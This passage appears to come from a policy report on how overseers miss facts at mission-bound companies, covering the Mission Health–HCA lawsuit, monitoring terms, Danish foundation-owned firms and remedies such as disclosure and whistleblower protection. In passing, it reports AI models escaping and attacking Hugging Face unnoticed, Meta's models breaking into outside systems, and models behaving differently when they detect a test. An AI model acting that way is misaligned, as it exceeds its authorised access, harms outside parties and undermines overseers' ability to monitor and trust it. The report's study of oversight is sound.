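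Both the seller and the state knew about the problem before the sale. Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the list to be a general description of what the hospital did. HCA insisted on a literal list, and Paulus agreed, writing that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer on the attorney general's team, warned colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA says," she wrote, referring to the purchase agreement. The attorney general, Josh Stein, required several changes to the contract, but none to this section.

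The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) made these exchanges public. They show that Stein's staff had read the clause and understood its weakness before he let the sale go ahead, so opacity did not cause the gap.

### The lawsuit against HCA

Patients, doctors and nurses supplied much of the evidence that care had declined. Cancer patients protested against HCA's decision to close a cancer centre's pharmacy, and Stein told the company he was concerned, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein's Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). Federal inspectors found that incidents in 2022 and 2023 had put emergency patients in "immediate jeopardy".

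Stein sued in December 2023. The contract gives Dogwood the first right to enforce HCA's promises, so he could sue only on Dogwood's behalf, and only after notifying it and giving it 40 days to act. HCA disputes that he gave proper notice.

The state and HCA disagree about what "discontinue" means. The state argues that HCA must keep services at or above their pre-sale level, and that a service can be so bad that HCA has in effect discontinued it. HCA says it only has to avoid eliminating a service completely. It argues, for example, that it did not discontinue complex treatment for blood cancers, because it treated at least four patients. The number of new cancer patients seen by the hospital's own oncologists fell from 128 in December 2022 to 10 in December 2023, which looks like a serious breach on the state's reading but may not be one on HCA's.

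The evidence on emergency care also conflicts. Two employees testified that intensive care nurses often had three patients each, above the trauma programme's limit of two. HCA's chief nurse testified that this happened fewer than four times a month. HCA also points out that the hospital kept its trauma designation throughout 2023, but the state reviews that designation only once every four years.

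In July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp sent most of the case to trial. She agreed with the state that HCA must provide the services, not just supply rooms and equipment for any doctor who chooses to use them. She rejected a claim about ear, nose and throat surgery because the state had identified no evidence for it. She left the meaning of "discontinue" for trial. HCA cited Harrod's warning to argue that the state could not now claim a broader meaning, and the trial will have to settle that too.

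When McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reported the ruling, about seven and a half of the ten years had passed and the court had set no trial date. Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson's Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed* noted that Earp was retiring. Mission Health changed its name and began winding down after the sale, so its official witness on what the contract meant was the executive in charge of the wind-down.

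### Four questions about monitoring

Both states had to decide who would monitor the buyer, who would pay for the monitoring, how long the duties would last, and whether the monitor could demand documents or only receive them. California and Delaware faced the same choices with OpenAI in 2025. The last column covers California's memorandum.

| | Steward | Mission Health | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
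| Who watches? | Attorney general and health department | Dogwood and an independent monitor; the attorney general if Dogwood doesn't act | Attorney general |
| Who pays? | Steward, with one payment of $1.5 million | Dogwood for its own checks, from the sale proceeds; the state for its lawsuit | Mostly the state; the Foundation pays for experts who review major changes |
| How long do the duties last? | Three to five years for most | Ten years, then weaker duties | No expiry date |
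| Can the watcher demand documents? | Yes, for the five-year study | The attorney general could send questions, but got HCA's internal papers by suing | Yes, and OpenAI must also supply information regularly |

On duration, the OpenAI agreement is clearly the strongest, since Steward could simply wait for the ban on selling assets to expire.

OpenAI's agreement does less to fund oversight. Steward paid the attorney general's office $1 million in advance for outside experts, so it could not withhold the money if it disliked a report. The sum was modest for a company with almost $2 billion in yearly revenue, but it paid for the analysis that revealed the shifted costs. California must mostly find its own staff and experts to oversee OpenAI, which is far larger than Steward and technically harder to understand.

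A right to demand documents helped in Massachusetts while Steward was willing to comply. CHIA also had a legal right to Steward's accounts, which a court confirmed, but Steward still withheld them until it was close to bankruptcy. California alleges that OpenAI has provided little useful information in response to its subpoenas. If that is true, an agreement without an expiry date gives the state more time to press for answers, but a penalty for each late or incomplete reply would give OpenAI a stronger reason to provide them.

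The gap in Mission's contract was in the wording of the promise, so none of the four questions would have exposed it. OpenAI's mission-only rule has a similar weakness, because "safety and security" is undefined. California could ask OpenAI to agree on a written definition now, while the people who negotiated the agreement are still there to explain what they meant.

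## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases involve three AI developers and seven hospital groups or health insurers. OpenAI has four rows in the table because different overseers missed different facts about it.

| Case | Missing fact | Who lacked it | Where it sat | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: profit caps | The limits on investors' returns | The public | Investors' contracts | Only in fragments, through the press | Outsiders could not price what the charity gave up in 2025 |
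| OpenAI: Startup Fund | Altman owned it | The public and, by Toner's account, the charity's directors | The fund's ownership papers | Press report | Altman handed over control |
| OpenAI: exit agreements | Critics could lose vested equity | Regulators, the public | Exit agreements and the Aestas papers | Leak to a journalist | OpenAI withdrew the threat |
| OpenAI: safety since 2025 | Details of models' escapes, and what the SSC knew | California's attorney general, the public | Internal records | Partly, through the victim, OpenAI's reports and testimony | California sued |
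| Anthropic | Who could overrule the trust | The public | Probably the unpublished trust agreement | Required filing | Investors could read the new rules before buying |
| xAI | It had dropped public benefit status | The public | Nevada's public register | Press report 15 months later | Nothing known |
| Health Net | The application to convert; the company's market value | The public; the regulator | A public file nobody announced; nowhere until rivals bid | Press reports and rival bids | Charity got about three times the first offer |
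| Blue Cross of California | Nothing important | | | A new commissioner reopened the deal | $3.2 billion for charity |
| CareFirst | Both bidders had objected to executives' bonuses | CareFirst's chairman | Managers' and bankers' files | Regulator's inquiry | Regulator refused the sale |
| St. David's | How much charity care the partnership gave | The charity itself | Nowhere, since nobody wrote the report | IRS audit | A jury let the charity keep its exemption |
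| Allegheny | The group's real losses | Trustees, bondholders | Finance staff's schedules | Suppliers' complaints, then bankruptcy | Creditors got about 12 cents on the dollar |
| Steward | How money moved around the group | Massachusetts | Accounts Steward withheld | Partly, through its landlord's filings and bankruptcy | The state advanced $72 million |
| Mission Health | Nothing important | | | A lawsuit showed that state lawyers had seen the weak clause | A trial over what the clause means |

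Most of these cases became known through a dispute or a failure. The list therefore leaves out complicated corporate groups that behaved well and any that hid something successfully. It can show how overseers come to miss facts, but not how often this happens.

### Recurring routes to opacity

The next table counts organisations, so the highest possible number is ten.

| Route | Number | Organisations |
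|---|---|---|
| Overseers depended on information from the people they were checking | 7 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Health Net, CareFirst, St. David's, Allegheny, Steward |
| The same people were on both sides of a deal or a supervisory relationship | 5 | OpenAI, xAI, Health Net, Blue Cross, Allegheny |
| Key terms were in unpublished contracts | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Key terms could change outside the public charter | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
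| A lawful step needed no announcement | 2 | xAI, Health Net |
| Nobody had the fact | 2 | OpenAI, St. David's |

Most commonly, overseers depend on the company's own account, which can happen without any special corporate structure. Anthropic's trustees are a mild example. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse their requests for information if answering would take clearly unreasonable effort or expense. This is a sensible limit on pointless requests, but it also means that Anthropic is the first to judge whether a request is worth answering.

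Unpublished contracts caused trouble only at the AI companies. The insurers and hospitals also had contracts, but a regulator usually read the important ones before a sale, and in Maryland the public could read the file too. California's attorney general is entitled to the SSC's contract with OpenAI Group PBC, so the AI cases differ mainly in having no public file.

Amendments outside the charter are harder to count because neither example is certain. OpenAI reportedly changed its rules to let the profit caps grow, and the power of Anthropic's stockholders to override the trustees probably came from the trust agreement. xAI, by contrast, amended a public document, but the change still went unreported for more than a year.

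Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards must supervise themselves. Allegheny had the opposite problem, because its boards had mostly separate trustees who knew little about the rest of the group. Musk was on both sides of xAI's later mergers, but that did not help hide the company's exit from public benefit status.

### Complexity against the rival causes

One way to test whether corporate complexity kept a fact from overseers is to imagine each organisation as a single company with the same managers and disclosure rules. If the managers could have hidden the fact just as easily in that company, complexity was not the cause.

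Complexity passes this test in three of the ten cases. Allegheny needed an affiliate outside its consolidated accounts to produce part of its false income. Massachusetts could not follow money through Steward's national group. At OpenAI, the chain of companies kept the Startup Fund off the charity's tax return and made the charity's stake hard to value. In each case, the organization's reporting also limited what overseers could see. Allegheny's managers falsified accounts, Steward refused to file its accounts, and OpenAI left the ownership-percentage columns of a form blank.

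At Blue Cross of California, the two-company structure was a workaround, but it hid nothing important from the regulator.

Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. The structure created the fact that overseers couldn't see, because without the trust there would have been no override to keep private. But secrecy is the better explanation, because Anthropic could have published the trust agreement at any time, and doing so would have solved the problem without removing any entity or share class.

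The simpler companies in these cases were no easier to see into, which suggests that complexity is not the main reason overseers see so little. xAI had the simplest mission lock of the three AI developers and dropped it unnoticed. Few of the benefit corporations in Murray's study had produced their required reports. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law makes companies disclose so little.

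Managers of conventional companies also hide failures. Gadinis (2026) lists scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew of the problems long before outsiders did. None of these companies had a mission lock. The list doesn't rule out complexity as a cause, though, since it includes Enron, which used a network of partnerships to keep debt out of its accounts.

Gadinis also draws attention to gaps in what management itself knows, a cause distinct from complexity, secrecy and weak enforcement. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Even an overseer with every contract and a full right of inspection can't learn what management doesn't know. OpenAI's management didn't know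 that its models were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was happening.

### Disclosure that the structures created

Some of the most useful information about OpenAI exists only because a charity is at the top of its corporate structure, and an ordinary private company would not have had to disclose it. The Foundation reported the value of its stake in the business on its public Form 990. Two attorneys general reviewed the restructuring and published their terms, which include a yearly mission report. Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust led to the release of private notes and to Kolter's testimony about delayed models.

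These disclosures came from legal duties attached to charities, which a chain of ordinary companies would not have had. A mission-bound structure can therefore both hide facts and lead to their disclosure, and simplifying it could make oversight worse. OpenAI's December 2024 plan, for example, would have removed most of the attorneys general's authority over the company.

### Alphabet and Meta

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary listed companies that develop AI with no charity or trust in control. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, and Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share classes with Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. Both publish audited accounts, so the public has long been able to read more about their finances than about OpenAI's.

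A parent group's accounts reveal less about a particular AI laboratory than separate accounts would. If a separately listed laboratory with $5 billion in revenue loses $500 million by withdrawing an unsafe model, the loss equals 10% of revenue and investors will almost certainly hear about it. If the laboratory belongs to a group with $400 billion in revenue, the same loss equals 0.125%, and the group may decide that it is too small to mention. SpaceX's accounts are similarly limited as a source on xAI.

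The larger difference is that nobody outside can hold Alphabet or Meta to an AI mission. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but it was not legally binding (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), so investors could read the promise but not enforce it.

Comparing companies by opacity alone makes Alphabet and Meta look better than they should, because a company that has made no binding promise has no facts to hide about whether it is keeping one. Meta's models also broke into outside systems by accident, so a conventional structure does not protect a company from the kind of failure OpenAI had.

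### Danish companies owned by foundations

Research on foundation-owned companies covers a larger sample, and researchers did not choose the companies for their scandals. In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The foundations' boards mostly appoint their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

For *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 of these companies between 2003 and 2008. They left out banks and very small firms, and included only companies in which the foundation held more than half the votes. They then gave each foundation a point for each of six features:

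- no more than two of its directors also sit on the company's board
- private investors own some of the company
- the company's shares trade on a stock exchange
- the foundation controls more than one company
- the foundation has a separate address
- its charter includes a general charitable purpose

The highest possible score is five, because a company's outside shares count as either private or listed. The score is meant to capture how far the foundation's directors stand back from the company and judge it as an owner would. An earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called this "managerial distance".

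Companies whose boards shared no more than two directors with the foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while the others earned 3.8%. For an average-sized company in the sample, with assets of 3 billion kroner, the difference comes to 78 million kroner a year. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher.

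Returns were highest where some, but no more than a quarter, of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about them.

Profits could lead to separation rather than result from it, since a profitable company can more easily afford separate directors and offices. To check, the researchers scored 84 of the foundations as they were in 1998. Those scores predicted later profits, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. Foundations with higher scores also replaced chief executives more often, particularly at companies that were doing badly, which is a plausible way for separation to raise profits. But the check relies on a single early year, and the result for shared directors is weak when the researchers test it apart from the rest of the index. They think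 the raw gap in returns is too large for board separation alone to explain.

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, or 82%, also sit on the PBC's board. For that share to fall below a quarter, only two directors could sit on both boards. The Foundation could still stay informed, because Kolter and Christiano already observe the PBC's meetings without a vote. Anthropic, by contrast, had no trustees on its board when Fried and Reiter examined it in early 2026, so its trustees need good reports from the company.

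The comparison is seriously limited because Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit. Most Danish foundations exist partly to keep a business successful, so a profitable company is evidence that the foundation is doing its job. The OpenAI Foundation may sometimes have to make its company less profitable. Separate directors might be just as good at noticing safety failures as poor returns, but the Danish data can't show this. Hansmann and Thomsen also suggest that directors work hard because they see themselves as heirs to a founder, who has usually died, whereas founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic.

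Denmark's foundation-owned banks are closer to the conversion cases. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become listed companies under foundations, and it required most of a foundation's directors to come from the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. In 2011 the legislature dropped the requirement for shared directors. The banks had performed poorly before converting, so shared directors were probably only part of the problem.

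Danish foundations also have a specialised regulator and must publish annual reports and disclose conflicted transactions in audited accounts. Hansmann and Thomsen think this may partly explain why so few cases of self-dealing have surfaced. If so, a foundation-controlled company can be reasonably open when the law requires the right documents.

Later work is broadly favourable. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of European and US research, calls foundation ownership financially sustainable but warns that it depends on a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted". IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures. Such scores often rely on what companies publish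 about themselves, so they are weak evidence about facts a company would like to hide.

The United States has few comparable companies, because a 1969 tax law bars private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation.

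### Legal scholarship on AI companies

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) treats OpenAI as part of a wider spread of nonprofit control from Europe to the United States. It distinguishes companies that nonprofits control for income from those they control to pursue a social mission. Fried and Reiter use that distinction to argue that Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor guides to OpenAI. The entities that control those two companies need profits to pay for a school or medical research, so they want much the same thing as other investors.

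This objection applies to the Danish evidence on profit, but less to the evidence on boards, because a director who sits on both boards has to judge their own work, whether the standard is profit or safety.

Fried and Reiter's evidence is thin, since they could find only three companies whose self-appointed guardians can override investors for the sake of a conflicting mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that informed guardians can still do harm, arguing that the directors who dismissed Altman endangered investors and then lost much of the influence they were trying to use. Better information would make such mistakes less likely, but would not give guardians good judgement. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help the public much, because less restrained competitors could pursue whatever those companies gave up.

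*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, three specialists in nonprofit and tax law, applies most directly because it is about OpenAI. It examines the capped-profit structure and warns that the for-profit companies might put their interests ahead of the charity's. It calls it imperative for some government authority to "remain alert", but California's later difficulties getting documents suggest that alertness may not be enough. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how often charities lose control of their subsidiaries.

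Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, say a conversion must give the nonprofit fair market value for its assets, make it independent of OpenAI, and preserve its purpose. The October 2025 deal kept the purpose and the charity's control, but it left the charity with little independence because the two boards share most of their directors. Aprill considers the deal stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Discussing the shared directors, she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

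Gadinis reports that in July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, that PBC directors must balance stockholders' interests with those of others, while directors of traditional corporations must focus on stockholders' wealth. The ruling clarifies PBC directors' duties but doesn't give the public any new way to find out how they struck the balance.

### Remedies

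No single remedy would have worked in every case.

| Remedy | Where it would have helped most | Where it would have done little | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish trust and control agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Allegheny, where managers falsified accounts | Some terms are confidential |
| Give the overseeing body its own staff and lawyers | OpenAI, CareFirst, Allegheny | xAI, which had no such body | Cost, and staff may grow too close to the company |
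| Require monitors, with the company paying in advance | Steward, St. David's | Mission Health, where the promise was vague | Few people have the skills |
| Let more people sue | OpenAI | Blue Cross, where the state had the power to act | Competitors may abuse the right |
| Disclosure and whistleblower duties in AI laws | OpenAI's exit agreements and safety incidents | Disputes over who controls a trust | Companies may promise less |

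Publishing the agreements is the easiest option, since the documents already exist. OpenAI could release the SSC's contract, the written consent that defines the committee's authority, and the Support and Services Agreement. Anthropic could publish its trust agreement in full. Both could black out commercially sensitive passages, as companies already do in SEC filings. The large stockholders best placed to undo the structure probably know the terms already, which should ease any worry an investor might have that publication would show a hostile party how to do it.

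The documents should also make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, although the SSC may halt a release. xAI's exit shows that filing a document isn't enough, so companies should also have to announce any change to its main terms.

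Overseers most often lack a clear view of a company because they depend on its own account, a problem that separate staff would address. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. Independent lawyers would cost much less. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own independent lawyers.

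OpenAI's objection to "fragmented governance" has some merit here, because two teams may duplicate work and more people would have access to sensitive models. The Danish study raises a less obvious concern, because foundations with their own full-time chief executive, about a third of the sample, tended to control less profitable companies. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such executives may come to identify with the business they are supposed to judge. The Foundation could reduce that risk by rotating its staff and barring them from taking jobs at the PBC for a few years.

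Outside monitors can help for the same reason, and Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept evaluators working inside it. It matters who chooses the monitors. The SEC alleged that staff at Allegheny's outside auditor helped to hide the losses. An attorney general could appoint the monitor and have the company pay several years' fees in advance, as Steward did, so that the company could not withhold them over an unwelcome report. The monitor would also need a precise promise to check, so OpenAI and California would first have to define "safety and security".

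Wider standing to sue would help when attorneys general don't act. Fried and Reiter think attorneys general may "lack the will, the means or the political clout" to protect the public interest at OpenAI. California has since shown some will by suing, but it did so after a serious incident. Private lawsuits can also bring out evidence, as Musk's did. His case also shows the danger of such lawsuits, because he owned a competitor that could have gained from delaying OpenAI's restructuring.

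A narrower right would be safer. A state could let its attorney general authorise a few nonprofits to sue, with limits on what confidential material they may see. Anthropic could also add an enforcer to its trust who acts for the public. The trustees would then have reason to worry about neglecting the mission as well as about neglecting the investors.

State AI laws apply regardless of a company's corporate form. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

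The law's penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's older framework committed it to stop developing a model that reached critical capabilities, and to work with outsiders on testing. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 omits the commitment to stop development and, on outside testing, states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input." Legislators could set minimum contents for these frameworks, but advances in the technology might soon make the rules outdated. Gadinis notes that companies understand their systems better than regulators do.

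Whistleblower protection is harder for a company to avoid through careful legal drafting. People inside or close to the organisation supplied crucial information at OpenAI, Allegheny and Mission Health. Protection would not have exposed everything, because employees often see only one part of a problem. A disclosure made straight to the press can also endanger security, but a confidential channel to the state reduces that danger. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. If they had also told the attorney general's office, an official with the power to demand documents would have known what to ask for.
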